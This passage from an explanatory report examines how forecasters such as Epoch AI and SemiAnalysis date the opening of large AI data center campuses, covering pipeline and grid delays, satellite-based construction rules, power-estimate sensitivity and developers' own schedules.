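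The Stargate campus in New Mexico depends on natural gas from a new pipeline, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and a contract set the pipeline's in-service date as August 15, 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review, and the pipeline company stated under oath that it had no viable alternative route. The campus was originally due to start operating in late 2026, but SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029.

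Grid connections can also limit a site that has plenty of land. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that Abilene could grow to 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. Transformers were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager almost considered having the company assemble its own.

The work inside a finished shell is hard to see from above. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating five months, or 150 days, after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there. It applies this rule to other companies' buildings as well as Amazon's. The March forecast for Fayetteville may have come from the rule, since the fourth building's roof was almost complete on October 14, 2025, 150 days before March 13. By February the building appeared to have all its mechanical equipment, but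 in May equipment was still lying around it. Epoch AI settled on June 14, about three months later than the rule gives.

Developers also change their plans. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, and OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene that Microsoft then took over. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that 51% of the giant projects proposed from 2021 to 2024 will shrink or never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues' objection to counting speculative projects also applies to this figure. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by listing only sites where construction has begun.

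In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected the fourth and fifth buildings at Google's Omaha campus in January and July 2027. A picture from May 2026 showed empty ground on their sites, and Epoch AI now expects both buildings a year later. The delay also raised the finished campus's projected computing capacity from about 320,000 to 904,000 H100e, probably because later dates imply newer chips.

Errors in estimated power can cause errors in dates. The March date for New Carlisle relies on an estimate of 1,092 MW. If every building there used 10% less power, the total would have been 983 MW, and the campus wouldn't have passed a gigawatt until the next buildings started in October. The delay would be nine months instead of two, although the buildings opened on the same days. The date for Colossus 2 is much less sensitive to such errors, because its June increase took it well past a gigawatt.

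Companies mean different things by "operational". Epoch AI notes that some use it for the day a site begins to draw power, and others for the day a cluster of chips comes online.

### The companies' own dates

Outsiders' forecasts have not always been more realistic than builders', partly because outsiders use the builders' schedules. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast mentioned that xAI was projecting only 12 months to build Colossus 2. The forecast gave February 2026 as the date for a gigawatt, and the end of that month is 12 months after land clearing began. By Epoch AI's later dating, xAI took 15.5 months.

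The July forecast for Abilene was also close to the developer's plan. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to power the first two buildings by the middle of that year and complete the other six in mid-2026. The first building started about three months late. Crusoe (2026) then moved completion of the campus to the end of 2026. Three weeks later, Epoch AI was still projecting the third quarter. It corrected the date within days, after Oracle's post about 200 MW, but for most of that April the developer's public schedule was better than Epoch AI's forecast.

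Satellite pictures helped more when there was a fresh one to check against a claim. When Epoch AI disputed Musk's January announcement about Colossus 2, it also moved its own forecast for a gigawatt to May, according to 3DTested. That now looks right or about a month early. Musk's forecast of 1.5 GW in April did worse. By total facility power, the site didn't pass that mark on Epoch AI's figures until November:

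1,246 MW × 1.4 = 1,744 MW

Musk was therefore about seven months too early by that measure. If Musk meant IT power, xAI still hasn't reached 1.5 GW.

Smaller developers have made worse forecasts over shorter periods. In March 2025, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of the year. In mid-December, Knuhtsen and colleagues found about 25 MW with power, and a picture showed workers still installing the chillers for the next 25 MW. Late suppliers had delayed the project by two months, and fitting out the building took far longer than putting up the shell. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of four. That is still fast for a data center, so the missed date reflects an unrealistic schedule more than slow construction.

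The developer Core Scientific was due to hand over capacity at Denton, Texas, to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. A picture from October 29 showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay. Predicting the delay didn't require a precise model, because a building with no cooling can't open in two months. Epoch AI lists only 40,000 H100e there at the end of 2025, about a sixth of what it expected by mid-2026.

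Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that SemiAnalysis' forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months for North American data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. Such small changes don't show that the forecast is accurate. Axios quotes a more testable finding from Sightline, that developers who signed power and equipment contracts early are bringing capacity online quickly. If that is right, the contracts should help to predict which sites open on time.

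Several of these forecasters can be compared once the New Mexico campus is finished. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it expected delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027. In November Epoch AI projected completion in 2028. They could both be right, since the first building may open a year before the last, but both are wrong if the site won't have power until 2029, as SemiAnalysis predicts.
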